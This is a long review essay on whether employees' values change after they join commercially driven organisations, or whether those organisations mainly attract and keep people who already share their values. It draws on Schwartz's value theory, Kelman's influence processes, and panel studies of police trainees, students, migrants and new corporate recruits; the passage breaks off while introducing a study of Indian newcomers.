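# Whether employees' values change after joining organisations with commercial mandates

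## What counts as a change in values, and how it is told apart from selection

Researchers who study value change at work ask whether people come to hold different values after they join an organisation, or whether organisations mostly attract and keep people who already held those values. Psychologists call it socialisation when a newcomer learns, and perhaps adopts, an organisation's norms and values, and self-selection when people choose an employer that suits the values they have. They have looked for both in police forces, accounting firms, hospitals, factories and banks. The question is sharpest when the employer has a commercial mandate (a standing need to earn revenue or a return for investors, whatever its other goals) and the newcomer joined for ethical reasons. Safety staff at AI developers, who work to reduce the harm that AI systems may do, are a recent example.

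Suppose an engineer joins a maker of infusion pumps, which deliver drugs to hospital patients at a steady rate, because she wants the pumps to be safer. At her interview she says she would never ship a pump with a known fault. Three years later she defends shipping one. She may care less about patients. She may care just as much but have learned, for instance, that the old pumps still on the wards fail more often than the new one. She may disagree with the decision and be telling her manager what he wants to hear. She may have moved from testing pumps to running the product line, where she is responsible for delays. Or she may think what she always thought but have noticed that nobody in the company says it aloud. Her values have changed only if she cares less about patients, and a colleague who hears her speak in one meeting can't tell whether she does.

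### Values, and what people mistake for them

Schwartz (2022), the psychologist whose theory most of this research uses, describes values as beliefs, tied to feelings, about which goals are worth pursuing. People rank their values, use them to judge actions and other people, and apply them across situations. Values are broader than attitudes and norms, which concern particular actions, objects or settings.

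The engineer's concern for patients she will never meet is a value, and it probably also affects how she votes and what she gives to charity. Her dislike of early releases is an attitude, a judgement about one kind of thing. Her view that the old pumps fail more often is a factual belief, which is true or false regardless of what she cares about. The company has a norm, a shared expectation about conduct, that engineers raise objections before the release meeting rather than during it. She has picked up a script, a sequence of steps for a familiar situation that she follows with little deliberation: log the fault, grade it, and close the ticket if the grade is low. What she said at her interview was a stated commitment, a declaration of what she will or will not do on ethical grounds.

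An employee can drop a commitment without losing the value behind it. If the old pumps do kill more patients, the engineer may abandon her promise out of the same concern for patients that led her to make it. Conversely, she might stop caring much about patients and still refuse to ship a faulty pump, because the regulator would fine the company. According to Schwartz, people are rarely conscious of their values in everyday decisions, and notice them mainly when an action brings cherished values into conflict. An engineer following a script to close her fortieth ticket of the week may feel no such conflict, so her conduct can drift far from her values without the values changing.

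### Ten values on a circle

The theory has ten basic values, each with its own goal. Schwartz, in *Basic Human Values*, defines them briefly:

- self-direction: independent thought and action
- stimulation: excitement, novelty and challenge
- hedonism: pleasure for oneself
- achievement: personal success by the standards of one's society
- power: status, and control over people and resources
- security: safety and stability
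- conformity: restraint of impulses that would upset others or break social expectations
- tradition: respect for the customs of one's culture or religion
- benevolence: the welfare of people with whom one is in frequent contact
- universalism: the welfare of all people, and of nature

Schwartz arranges the ten values in a circle, so that neighbours have similar motives and values on opposite sides tend to conflict. He cites samples from 67 nations in support. The circle can be summarised by two axes. One sets openness to change against conservation, and the other sets self-transcendence (universalism and benevolence) against self-enhancement (power and achievement). The second matters more here because the worry about commercial employers is that their staff move along it, from concern for others towards concern for their own success.

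People can pursue opposing values, though not in a single act, so an engineer can want both a promotion and safe pumps and work towards each on different days. Self-transcendence includes both benevolence, which is concern for the people around her, and universalism, which extends to strangers. If she grows devoted to her team but loses interest in the patients, most people would call that an important change, yet a combined score for self-transcendence might not move.

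Researchers measure values with questionnaires. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) describes the two that Schwartz and his colleagues developed. In the Schwartz Value Survey, people rate each of 57 terms from −1 (opposed to their values) to 7 (of supreme importance). The Portrait Values Questionnaire describes fictitious people by what they consider important, and respondents say how much each one resembles them. Because values are priorities, analysts commonly subtract a person's average score across all items from each separate score. An engineer who rates helpfulness 6 and success 4, then rates them 5 and 3 a year later, still has the same priorities even though she gives lower ratings.

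Schwartz also argues that people adapt their values to their circumstances, coming to care more about what they can readily attain and less about what they cannot. Jobs that leave people free to choose, for example, tend to raise the importance they place on self-direction. By that rule, a company that rewards success and gives staff few chances to help strangers should make achievement more important to them and universalism less so. But Schwartz makes an exception for power and security, which matter more to people who lack them. A generous salary should therefore make power values less important, whereas a critic of commercial employers would expect the opposite.

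### Going along, belonging and agreeing

The social psychologist Herbert Kelman spent much of his career studying the gap between what people say under pressure and what they think. In *Interests, Relationships, Identities* (2006), he describes his doctoral research, in which seventh-grade pupils received a message about comic books that contradicted their opinions and then wrote essays giving their views. Some pupils were strongly encouraged to side with the message and promised an attractive reward for doing so, while others had far more freedom. The pupils under pressure conformed most in their essays, but questionnaires before and after showed that the freer pupils had changed their minds more.

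Kelman later decided that a split between public conformity and private acceptance was too crude, and replaced it with three processes. In compliance, a person accepts influence to gain a reward or approval, or to avoid punishment or disapproval. In identification, they accept it to keep up a relationship that has become part of who they are, either by living up to a role or by modelling themselves on someone. In internalisation, they accept it because it fits their own value system. Kelman expected compliance to show only when someone is watching. He expected identification to show without a watcher, but only while the relationship is on the person's mind, and an internalised view to show whenever the relevant values are at stake, though other considerations can outweigh it.

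*Compliance, identification, and internalization* (Kelman, 1958) reports the experimental test. Black college freshmen heard one of four taped interviews about an aspect of the Supreme Court's 1954 decision on school segregation. Depending on the interview, the speaker came across as having control over rewards, as attractive, as credible, or, for comparison, as none of these. The students then filled in three questionnaires: one with the speaker able to see their answers, one with only a reminder of him, and one with neither. Students who heard the speaker with control over rewards showed a changed opinion only when he could see their answers. Those who heard the attractive speaker showed it only when they had him in mind, and those who heard the credible speaker showed it on all three questionnaires.

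If the pump engineer is complying, she will defend the early release in front of her manager but not in a survey that she trusts to be anonymous. If she identifies with the company, she will defend it in the survey too, because she fills it in at her desk as a member of the product team, but the view should fade some time after she leaves. If she has internalised the view, she will still hold it in her next job. An anonymous staff survey can therefore rule out compliance but not identification, so interviews with former staff are more useful than one would expect from their small numbers.

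Even internalisation, in Kelman's sense, need not involve a new value. He describes it as a change in how a person thinks their existing values are best served. If data persuade an engineer that early release saves patients, she has internalised the company's position without changing her values. It is also uncertain how well Kelman's model applies to three years in a job, since he says he designed it for a single one-way message, such as a tape recording. An employer can pay, befriend and convince the same person in the same week, so compliance, identification and internalisation are probably mixed in most real cases.

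### Who comes and who goes

The average values of a company's staff can also shift without any employee's values changing. The psychologist Benjamin Schneider made this point in "The People Make the Place", and Schneider (2020) restates it in *People Management in Work Organizations*. In his attraction-selection-attrition model, an organisation's character depends on who is attracted to it, whom it selects and who stays. Engineers who would hate working for a commercial pump maker never apply. Interviewers prefer applicants who seem to fit, and hires who fit badly leave sooner. After ten years of this, the staff will resemble one another closely, even if the job changed nobody's values.

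Schneider's examples (the differences between accountants and advertising people, and the failed merger of Chrysler and Mercedes) fit the model, but they would fit socialisation about as well. Direct tests are less favourable to the model. *Do People Make the Place?* tested the attraction step by having people choose between job offers from two organisations. The people who chose one organisation differed from those who chose the other in their need for achievement, but in none of the other needs measured, which the paper counts as weak support. This result covers only attraction, and it concerns psychological needs, which are not quite the same as values. Attrition could still have a strong effect, especially in a company where objecting is unpleasant and leaving is easy.

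Selection and change can produce the same average. In a hypothetical company of 100 staff, 60 people score 6 and 40 score 4 on a seven-point scale of commitment to safety, so the mean is 5.2. A few years later the mean is 4.8. In history A, 20 of the people who scored 6 have left, and their replacements score 4. In history B, 20 of the people who scored 6 have also left, but their replacements score 6, and the 40 high scorers who stayed have dropped from 6 to 5.

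| | At the start | End of history A | End of history B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff scoring 6 | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Staff scoring 5 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Staff scoring 4 | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| Mean of all 100 | 5.2 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Mean of the 80 who stayed throughout | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.5 |

The overall mean and the number of departures are the same in both. The spread of scores differs, but it does not reveal the cause: history A would end with the same spread if the 20 newcomers had scored 6 and 20 of the people who stayed had dropped from 6 to 4. The last row does show whether the people who stayed have changed, and to fill it in somebody has to know which answers came from which person. The arithmetic is general:

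change in the mean = (share who stay × their average change) + (share replaced × (newcomers' average − leavers' average))

For history A this gives 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × (4 − 6) = −0.4, and for history B it gives 0.8 × (−0.5) + 0.2 × (6 − 6) = −0.4. The two parts can also cancel out. If 40 of the original high scorers fall to 5, while 20 of the people who scored 4 leave and are replaced by people who score 6, the mean stays at 5.2 and a survey that reports only averages would show no change.

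### What a study needs

To separate the two histories, a researcher has to run a panel study, questioning the same people at least twice. This gives two measures of change. Mean-level change is the shift in the group's average score. Rank-order stability is the correlation between people's scores at the two dates, which stays high as long as they keep their places relative to one another. The average can shift even when the correlation is perfect. Among the 80 people who stay throughout history B, half lose a full point, but everyone who began above a colleague is still above that colleague at the end, so the correlation is 1.0. A report that employees' values are "stable" may be based on either measure.

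Researchers should give the first questionnaire before the employee starts work. If she first answers in her second month, any change since she started will look like something she brought with her. An earlier measure also lets researchers track value congruence, the match between her values and the organisation's. A close match on the day she is hired points to selection, while one that grows afterwards points to socialisation, provided the organisation's own values have not changed. Bardi and colleagues used this approach with English police trainees.

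A study also needs a comparison group, because people's values change without any help from an employer. Smallenbroek and Stanciu (2024), in *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, found that economic growth and unemployment affected how people rated their values, so a recession could shift the ratings of a whole intake of recruits. The best comparison is with people of the same age, in the same country and over the same years, who took a different job or none. This comparison is still imperfect because careers are not randomly assigned, and the values of people who choose a commercial employer may already have been changing differently from those of people who do not.

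People also drop out of studies. Smallenbroek and Stanciu point out that an earlier analysis of the same Dutch panel used only the 1,599 people who had answered every time, and that people with strong social values may be more willing to keep answering. Their own analysis used 10,860 people. The problem is worse in workplace research because a survey that reaches people through their employer loses them when they resign. If the people whose values have moved furthest from the company's are the ones who leave, the study will underestimate that movement.

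People's answers also vary between surveys even when their values have barely changed. The same paper cites an average correlation of 0.75 between value scores taken six weeks apart, too short a gap for much real change. One result is regression towards the mean: people who scored unusually high the first time, partly by chance, tend to score lower the next time. An employer that hires the most fervent applicants will probably see their scores fall a little even if their values haven't changed. A comparison group with equally high starting scores helps to show how much of the fall is due to this effect.

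The hardest problem is that people may reinterpret the scale. At 25 the engineer rates her helpfulness 6, comparing herself with her old classmates. At 28 she works beside people who spend their weekends at a hospice, and rates herself 5. She may be more helpful than before but have a stricter idea of what a 6 requires. Smallenbroek and Stanciu checked for a similar problem by testing measurement invariance, which means that each questionnaire item keeps the same relation to its underlying value from year to year. It held for the four values that had at least three items. This test can detect a shift that affects only some items, but if a person becomes stricter with herself on every item at once, the result looks identical to a real decline. A clean result for the Dutch population also does not guarantee one for the staff of a single firm with its own vocabulary.

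### How far adults' values move anyway

*Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood* (Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues, 2016) gives a baseline for the years in which most people start work. The researchers questioned 270 people aged 20 to 28 three times, at four-year intervals. The rank-order correlation, averaged over the ten values, was 0.69 across the first interval and 0.77 across the second. If the scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.69 means that a person who outscores another is still ahead four years later about 74% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. That is a good deal of reshuffling, but some of it must be noise, because the correlation can be as low as 0.75 after only six weeks.

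The same study compared how each person ranked the ten values over time. For three-quarters of respondents, the correlation between earlier and later rankings was above 0.45 in the first interval and above 0.61 in the second, so a minority had reordered their priorities quite thoroughly. When people did change, compatible values tended to move together, as the circle predicts. If joining an employer really moves someone towards self-enhancement, the change should therefore show across several values. A drop on a single item is more likely to be a changed attitude or a different reading of the question.

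The stability of values depends on age. *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence*, by Vecchione, Spagnolo, Daniel and colleagues, reports correlations of only 0.30 to 0.56 between adolescents' values three years apart. Smallenbroek and colleagues followed one group of highly educated German peace activists for 18 years and a sample of the general population for 26, and found that values kept changing until about age 40. A company that hires graduates is therefore hiring people whose values are still changing. Major life changes also seem to make values less stable. Smallenbroek and Stanciu report an average correlation of 0.56 over one to two years, from studies that they also cite for value change around migration and childrearing.

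Findings differ on how values ordinarily change with age. In both German samples, self-transcendence rose with age and self-enhancement fell, and *Ethics-Relevant Values in Adulthood* likewise found that self-interest and materialism declined. If that is normal, employees whose concern for others stays level through their thirties are falling behind their contemporaries, and a study without a comparison group would record no change. But Vecchione and colleagues found that both power and self-transcendence became more important to people in their twenties, and a three-year study in New Zealand, summarised by Smallenbroek and Stanciu, found that self-transcendence fell within individuals. A single figure for normal ageing therefore cannot replace a comparison group from the same place and years as the employees studied.

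*Intra-Individual Value Change in Adulthood*, a systematic review, covered 19 publications on 25 adult samples, each with at least two measurements of Schwartz's values. Rank-order stability was moderate to high, even among people going through potentially life-changing transitions. Mean-level changes were small and rarely went in the direction that theory or comparisons between age groups would predict. The review also found early experimental evidence that deliberate interventions can alter values. A claim that three years in a job remade a person's values therefore describes a larger change than studies usually find. But the average change would also be near zero if half of a company's recruits had grown more committed and the other half less.

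## Police recruits, business students and migrants: three studies of selection against change

Bardi, Buchanan and colleagues (2014), in *Value stability and change during self-chosen life transitions*, tested for both selection and socialisation among police trainees, university students and Polish migrants to Britain. They measured each group's values soon after the transition began and compared them with those of a suitable outside group to see whether the newcomers' values already fitted their new setting. They questioned the same people again, up to two years later, to see whether the fit had improved. They wrote that no earlier longitudinal study had shown adults taking on the values of a new setting.

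### Thirty-nine police trainees

A police force ought to be a good place to find socialisation. Trainees get formal instruction and close mentoring from experienced officers, and the job is harder for people with unsuitable values. Someone who values independent thought, for example, will struggle to enforce a law he disagrees with. Bardi and colleagues therefore expected trainees to value conformity and power more than the public did, and self-direction less. If training changes people's values, those gaps should widen. The researchers made no prediction for security, because police officers protect other people's safety by risking their own.

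In the second week of a two-year course, 81 trainees at an English police force filled in the Schwartz Value Survey. They had sworn an oath in court and had their uniforms, but had not yet worked alongside operational officers. Nine months later, after prison placements and supervised police duties, 63 trainees filled in the survey. Only 39 trainees answered both times, and the results come from those 39. The comparison group was 912 Britons of the same ages (19 to 44) from the European Social Survey, which uses representative national samples.

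| Value | Trainees compared with the public, second week | Trainees' change over nine months | 95% range for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity | +0.73 | −0.17 | −0.38 to +0.04 |
| Power | +0.56 | 0.00 | −0.39 to +0.39 |
| Self-direction | −0.21 | +0.10 | −0.07 to +0.27 |
| Universalism | −0.49 | −0.08 | −0.22 to +0.06 |
| Benevolence | −0.09 (not significant) | −0.05 | −0.21 to +0.11 |

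The comparison with the public is in standardised units because the European Social Survey uses a different questionnaire. The changes are in points on the nine-point scale. The ranges are calculated from the means, standard deviations and correlations that Bardi and colleagues published.

All three predictions about the trainees' starting values were correct. The trainees also cared less than the public about universalism and tradition, and more about achievement. Over the next nine months, none of the ten values changed significantly. Conformity fell slightly and self-direction rose slightly, the opposite of what socialisation into the police would produce.

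Bardi and colleagues call the initial gap small, at 0.07 on a measure that runs from 0 to 1. That figure probably understates the gap, because the measure depends on the relative size of the groups and they compared only 39 trainees with 912 members of the public. With two groups of equal size, the same differences would give about 0.3.

The evidence that nothing changed afterwards is more uneven. For conformity, it is stronger than such a small sample would suggest, because the data nearly rule out a rise. For power, the study shows little either way, because the data are consistent with a rise of nearly 0.4 of a point or an equal fall. Bardi and colleagues calculate that 34 people give an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized change, meaning an average shift half as large as the spread of individual shifts. But most average shifts that researchers find in adults' values are small, so a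 study of this size would miss many of them.

The power scale was also unreliable. Its items are supposed to measure the same thing, but at the start of training the trainees' answers to them were only weakly related (a reliability of 0.31, where 1 would be perfect). Trainees who rated social power highly tended, if anything, to rate wealth lower. Bardi and colleagues dropped the wealth item, sensibly, because police work brings authority but not riches. This raised the reliability to 0.47, which is still low. But the wish for wealth is the part of the scale most relevant to commercial employers, and the police study provides no evidence about it.

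An unchanged average can also hide large changes in individuals. Trainees' security scores in the second week barely predicted their scores nine months later. The correlation was only 0.12, compared with 0.53 to 0.82 for the other nine values. Bardi and colleagues suggest that the job made some trainees value security more and others less.

The second week is also rather late for a first measurement, because by then the trainees had applied, the force had chosen them, and they had given up other work. Their values could have differed from the public's because people with those values applied, because the force preferred such people, or because recruits began to adjust as soon as they had decided to join. They also answered in a police classroom, where new recruits might well feel that they ought to value conformity.

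### Two years of business or psychology

The student study handles timing better. Bardi and colleagues gave the same survey to business and psychology students at an English university at the start of their first, second and third years. Of the 308 psychology students and 319 business students who answered the first survey, 131 and 65 answered all three. Most of the losses arose because the researchers handed out questionnaires after lectures, and business students had more optional courses, so fewer of them were present all three times. Students who missed a later survey had begun with values similar to those of students who answered all three, except that the psychology students among them cared a little less about tradition.

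Psychology as a profession is about helping people, while business management rewards money and status. At the start of the first year, the psychology students already scored 0.46 of a point higher than the business students on benevolence, 0.51 higher on universalism and 1.19 lower on power. To check that these gaps had not opened in the first weeks of term, Bardi and colleagues surveyed 107 prospective students who were fairly or completely sure of their choice, 8 to 11 months before they were due to start. The gaps were about the same, at 0.35, 0.52 and 1.29. These were different people from the ones in the main study, so this is not a before-and-after comparison, but it is hard to see how studying business could have caused a difference among people who had not yet started their courses.

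None of those three values changed significantly in either group over the next two years. Business students' power score rose by 0.05. Allowing for sampling error, the true rise could have been as much as 0.36, which is less than a third of the gap between the two groups. The evidence that benevolence stayed stable is weaker. Business students' benevolence score fell by 0.13, and the data are compatible with a fall of 0.32, about 70% of the initial gap of 0.46.

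Some of the students' values changed, but not the ones their degrees were expected to affect. Psychology students came to care more about stimulation, hedonism and security and less about conformity, as people of that age living away from home might. Bardi and colleagues describe none of the business students' changes as significant, although their table marks a fall in conformity as significant.

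They also asked third-year students whether they were considering a career in helping others, in management, or in making a lot of money. Psychology students considering management had come to value power more than did classmates who had started at the same level, and those considering a money-making career had come to value benevolence less. Business students who were more confident in a money-making career tended to have come to value power more over the previous year. They tested many combinations of careers, values and years, so a few of these results could be flukes, but the link between management and power is unlikely to be one (p = 0.000009).

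The study can't show whether the change in values or the interest in management came first. A student may begin to want status and so consider management, or may choose management and then come to want what managers have. The same uncertainty would apply to the pump engineer who moves from testing to running a product line. If her values have shifted by the time she takes the job, the shift may be why she applied.

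### Eighteen months in Britain

For the third study, Bardi and colleagues recruited 418 Poles who had arrived in Britain within the previous three months and planned to stay at least two years. The researchers questioned them three times between 2007 and 2009, nine months apart, and analysed the answers of the 151 who responded every time and remained in Britain.

In the European Social Survey, Britons aged 20 to 40 cared more than Poles of the same age about self-direction, stimulation, hedonism and benevolence, and less about tradition, conformity, security and power. If people emigrate to places that suit their values, Poles newly arrived in Britain should differ from Poles in Poland in the same directions. They did on six of the eight values, but not on hedonism or benevolence.

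This time the migrants' values also changed after they arrived. A measure of how well the ten values together distinguish migrants from Britons, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly), fell from 0.31 on arrival to 0.26 after nine months and 0.16 after eighteen. Bardi and colleagues take this as evidence of socialisation into British values.

The results for individual values were less clear. Only self-direction and power changed significantly, and both rose. The migrants' self-direction was close to the British level when they arrived but well above it after eighteen months, so on this value they had become less like Britons. Bardi and colleagues had predicted that power would fall, because Britons value it less than Poles do. But the migrants had arrived valuing power even less than Britons, so the rise brought them closer to the British level, which the researchers count as socialisation.

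The migrants' values may have changed for other reasons. In Schwartz's theory, power matters more to people who lack it, and recent migrants are often short of money and standing. The study also ran through the financial crisis and had no comparison group in Poland answering the same questions on the same dates, so some of the change may have had nothing to do with Britain.

### How much of life has to change

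Across the three studies, people's values seemed to shift more towards the new setting when more of their lives changed. For the police trainees, mostly the working day changed. Students also had a new social circle and usually a new home. Migrants had all of these changes, plus a new language, culture, media and public services. Bardi and colleagues conclude that people's values adapt to a new setting mainly when many parts of life change together.

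Their explanation is that a person whose job leaves no room for a value can usually pursue it elsewhere. A police officer who likes to think for himself may have a hobby that allows it, or find a post designing courses for trainees. He would lose these outlets only if his free time, friends and home changed too. They cite an earlier study in which people who had experienced more life changes showed more change in their values, and another in which live-in military training altered recruits' personality traits within nine months. If they are right, the values of an engineer who joins a pump company across town and keeps her friends should change less than those of one who moves abroad for the job and spends her weekends with the colleagues she lives with.

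The idea is plausible, but three studies are thin support for it. The groups differed in much more than the amount of upheaval. The police study lasted nine months, the migrant study eighteen and the student study two years, and the migrants answered a different questionnaire. The samples also differed greatly in size. If the police trainees had changed how much they valued self-direction by as much as the migrants did, relative to the spread of individual shifts, a study of 39 people would have detected it only about a third of the time. It would have detected a shift like the migrants' in how much they valued power about 70% of the time. So the police trainees may look more stable than the migrants partly because there were fewer of them.

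Bardi and colleagues concede that a change confined to one important part of life, such as work, might also alter values over a longer period. Nine months of police training is short compared with a career. They add that people who already fit a setting have little need to change, and call for research on transitions that people did not choose. The trainees and business students mostly had the values that their new setting called for, but an idealist who joins a company despite its commercial aims does not, and may have more room to change.

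### What economics and business courses do

Critics have long accused economics courses of making people selfish, and business education has drawn similar complaints. Both are useful here because they expose young adults for months or years to the idea that people pursue their own interest, and critics fear something similar from commercial employers.

The values of business schools seem to differ from those of other professional schools. *Values in business schools* (Arieli, Sagiv and Cohen-Shalem, 2016) compared the websites and students of a business school with those of a school of social work. The business school gave more weight to power and achievement and less to benevolence and universalism, the same contrast as between the English business and psychology students. A comparison between schools can show that students' values match their school's, but not how they came to match.

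Racko, Strauss and Burchell (2017), in *Economics Education and Value Change*, followed 197 economics students in Latvia from the start of their first year to the end of their second. Eighty-five attended the Stockholm School of Economics in Riga, where students take little except economics and business and mix mainly with one another. The other 112 attended two Latvian universities, whose economics programmes include subjects such as philosophy, history and sociology. Students at all three came to value power and hedonism more and self-direction less.

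This conflicts with the English results. The students were of similar age, filled in the same survey, and were followed for roughly the same length of time.

| Value | Business students, England | Psychology students, England | Economics students, Latvia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | +0.05 (not significant) | +0.15 (not significant) | rose |
| Hedonism | 0.00 | +0.19 | rose |
| Self-direction | +0.03 (not significant) | −0.03 (not significant) | fell |

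Both results could be right, since one study covered economics students in Latvia and the other business students in England. But Racko and colleagues had no comparison group outside economics, so they cannot separate the effect of the courses from that of being 20 in Latvia. Hedonism also rose among the English psychology students, and nobody attributes that to their lectures. Vecchione and colleagues found that power, too, tends to become more important to people in their twenties. *The Values of Economics* (2019), a quasi-experimental study that compared existing groups rather than assigning people at random, likewise linked economics to more hedonism and power, less self-direction and possibly less universalism.

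The comparison between the schools is more informative because all the students were getting older in the same country. Power rose more at the Stockholm School than at the two universities, while hedonism and self-direction changed about equally. After adjusting for students' background and other differences, the extra rise in power was only just significant (p = 0.047). The schools also taught, and ran the survey, in different languages. Because Racko and colleagues looked at change, a steady effect of language on people's answers would cancel out, but other differences between the schools would not.

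Racko and colleagues then measured how much students mixed with others on their course, combining the share of close friends who were on it, attendance at house parties and birthdays, and hours spent studying together. At the Stockholm School, students who mixed more showed a larger rise in power and hedonism and a larger fall in self-direction. At the universities, mixing had no clear link with changes in power or self-direction. Students' initial values predicted neither which school they attended nor how much they mixed, so early selection does not easily explain the pattern. Students could still have sought out like-minded friends as their values changed.

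This part of the Latvian study supports Bardi's explanation, although the study's main result disagrees with hers. A student at the Stockholm School whose friends, parties and evenings were all tied to the course had few other places to pursue different values. How much of a person's life an institution takes up may matter more than how many things change when they enter it. If so, long hours and a workplace social life would be more worrying than the employer's commercial aims alone. None of these studies tested this directly, and Racko and colleagues did not record what the students talked about.

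The economist Daniele Girardi and three colleagues asked whether studying economics changes behaviour. They recruited 207 of the 295 students in five courses at the University of Massachusetts Amherst (Girardi 2024, *Does studying economics make you selfish and conservative?*). Four courses were in intermediate microeconomics, where undergraduates meet the most models of purely self-interested people, and the fifth was in nutrition. At the start and end of a semester, the students played games for real money that measured their generosity and whether they returned favours. They also guessed what other players would do and answered questions about policy.

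The estimate of the effect is a difference between two differences:

effect of economics = (change among economics students) − (change among nutrition students)

This removes any fixed difference between the people who choose each subject, as well as the effects of anything that happens to all students over a semester, such as exams. It still works only if both groups would have changed equally had neither studied economics.

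The economics students began the semester much more favourable to markets than the nutrition students, slightly further to the right and slightly less generous. Over the semester, the two groups' generosity and expectations of other people changed no differently, whether the economics course was conventional or included experiments on fairness and cooperation. The one exception was that economics students became more supportive of the statement that the country should prohibit immigrants unless they can be shown to improve residents' quality of life. Girardi, Mamunuru and colleagues (2019) estimated this increase at 0.33 of a standard deviation (standard error 0.13) in *Does Economics Make you Selfish?*, an earlier version of the analysis with 202 students. Most economics students still disagreed with the statement, and the result weakened once the team allowed for the number of outcomes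 tested.

If the study measured generosity about as precisely, that standard error implies that it would probably have missed an effect smaller than about a quarter of a standard deviation. *Does studying economics make you selfish?* (2023), a post on the economics blog Sex, Drugs and Economics, raises a different doubt. The Amherst department is well known for unorthodox economics, so it may attract students who would not be swayed by talk of rational self-interest, or it may teach even the standard textbooks in an unusual way. Girardi and colleagues acknowledge that one semester may be too short, and that the effect may come earlier, in introductory courses.

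Their result does not directly contradict the Latvian one. Racko and colleagues did not report on benevolence or universalism, and the Amherst team did not measure power or hedonism. A student could come to want more status and still give as much to charity. The Latvian study also covered two years, several times as long as the Amherst semester. *Business education*, a study of whether teaching prosocial values makes students behave more prosocially, supports the Amherst result on the narrower question of selfish behaviour. It found no sign that traditional business courses transmit self-oriented behaviour, and concluded that students choose programmes that suit the orientation they already have.

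Earlier research on behaviour is mixed. Conversable Economist's *Maybe Studying Economics Does Not Make You Selfish* (2024) quotes a review of it by Girardi and colleagues. Frey and Meier tracked students' real donations during their time at university and found no evidence that studying economics reduced them. In laboratory experiments, by contrast, a few minutes' exposure to economic language has made people play more selfishly or, in one case, made managers deliver bad news with less compassion. Girardi and colleagues suggest that such effects may wear off. If so, people could act more coldly in an office where they often hear about costs and benefits, but behave no differently outside work.

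Bauman and Rose, who also studied donations, found that economics courses reduced giving among students from other subjects but not among economics majors. Perhaps the majors had less left to learn about self-interest. This is a single result, and donations to a public interest group can also fall because students change their minds about the group. But it fits the suggestion that people who already suit a setting have less need to change. If that is right, the trainees, business students and economics majors in these studies are poor guides to what happens to a newcomer who does not fit.

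## Graduates starting work at accounting firms, a bank and an engineering company

New recruits fit their employer to different degrees, so researchers who follow a whole intake can compare people who fit from the start with people who do not. Chatman (1991), in *Matching People and Organizations*, took this approach with 171 entry-level auditors at eight of the largest public accounting firms in the United States, tracking their early careers and comparing each auditor's values with the firm's.

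### Auditors and their firms

To measure a match of this kind, researchers can ask a recruit to rank a list of values by importance, and ask people who know the firm well to rank the same list for the firm. The correlation between the two rankings is 1 if they are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For n values with no ties:

fit = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

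Here is an invented auditor with five values.

| Value | Firm's ranking | Auditor's ranking on joining | Auditor's ranking a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning clients | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Accuracy | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| High pay | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Helping colleagues | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Independence | 5 | 3 | 4 |

When she joins, the squared differences add up to 22, so her fit is 1 − 132/120 = −0.10. A year later, they add up to 8, so her fit is 0.60. She still puts accuracy first and pay last, but winning clients now matters more to her than helping colleagues or staying independent.

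A rise in fit means only that the recruit's and the firm's rankings of values have become more alike. If the firm had ranked helping colleagues first, a recruit who came for the money could have raised her fit by becoming kinder. Studies of fit therefore test whether newcomers adopt an employer's values, not whether commercial employers make people more selfish. An accounting firm may well value accuracy most, and it would not be worrying if an auditor came to do the same.

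Chatman found some support for both selection and socialisation. Recruits whose values already matched the firm's when they arrived adjusted to it more quickly. Recruits who went through the most vigorous socialisation fitted the firm's values better than other recruits. Those with the closest match were the most satisfied and were more likely to intend to stay and to actually stay.

Average fit also rises when badly matched recruits leave, so a rise does not by itself show that socialisation changed anyone's values. The link between vigorous socialisation and fit could also arise because recruits who already agree with the partners accept more of their invitations and get more of their time.

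Employers also do some of the matching before anyone starts. Cable and Judge (1997), in *Interviewers' Perceptions of Person-Organization Fit and Organizational Selection Decisions*, studied 38 interviewers assessing 93 applicants. The interviewers judged how well applicants' values matched the organisation's more accurately than chance, apparently by comparing their impression of each applicant's values with their employer's. An idealist who would clash with a firm may therefore never get an offer. Or she may learn to present herself as someone who wouldn't clash, and may do the same in a questionnaire soon after the interview.

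### Which kinds of induction go with change

Cable and Parsons avoided that problem in a study published in 2001. They surveyed people three times, first before their job search began and last 18 months after they graduated from college. They wanted to know whether the way a firm inducts its recruits affects how far the recruits' values move towards the firm's.

Researchers on socialisation sort induction practices into three groups: content, social support and context. Content covers whether a firm tells newcomers which steps they will go through and when. Social support covers whether newcomers have experienced colleagues to learn from, and whether the firm makes them feel wanted as they are or tries to strip away their old identity. Context covers whether newcomers train together, away from the job, or learn individually while doing it.

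In Cable and Parsons's study, changes in newcomers' values and their own sense of fitting in were both associated with the content and social practices, but not with the context practices. Newcomers' values therefore tended to move towards the firm's when they had a fixed timetable and a friendly senior colleague, but sitting in a classroom with the rest of the intake had no such association. This is a little surprising, since people who worry about indoctrination usually picture formal group training. *Breaking Them In or Eliciting Their Best?* (Cable, Gino and Staats, 2013) gives military basic training and Disney's "Traditions 101" course as examples of highly structured socialisation.

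The result for social support is more relevant to people who join a company with strong commitments. A newcomer whose colleagues welcome her existing identity has less reason to be guarded. In Kelman's terms, she may accept the firm's views in order to keep up an attractive relationship. If that is how it works, a pleasant employer could change people more than a harsh one. But Cable and Parsons did not assign induction practices to firms. Firms that give newcomers mentors and timetables may also differ from others in pay or hiring, and newcomers may find their colleagues more supportive because their own values are already moving towards the firm's.

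Feeling that one fits in is also weaker evidence than a change in values. Kim, Cable and Kim (2005), in *Socialization tactics, employee proactivity, and person-organization fit*, studied 279 pairs of employees and supervisors at seven South Korean organisations. Employees who had a more structured induction tended to feel that they fit in better, though the link depended on how proactive they were. A newcomer can feel that she fits in because her values have changed, because she has made friends, or because a well-run induction has persuaded her that she already shared the firm's values.

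### Three Indian companies

In *Impact of employment on newcomer's values*, Mulla and Krishnan (2022) measured Schwartz's values among newcomers to an engineering company, a bank and a car maker in India, beginning within three days of their joining. They expected the shift that critics of commercial employers fear, with self-enhancement rising and self-transcendence falling, because newcomers enter a competitive environment and hear stories about people who have done well in it.

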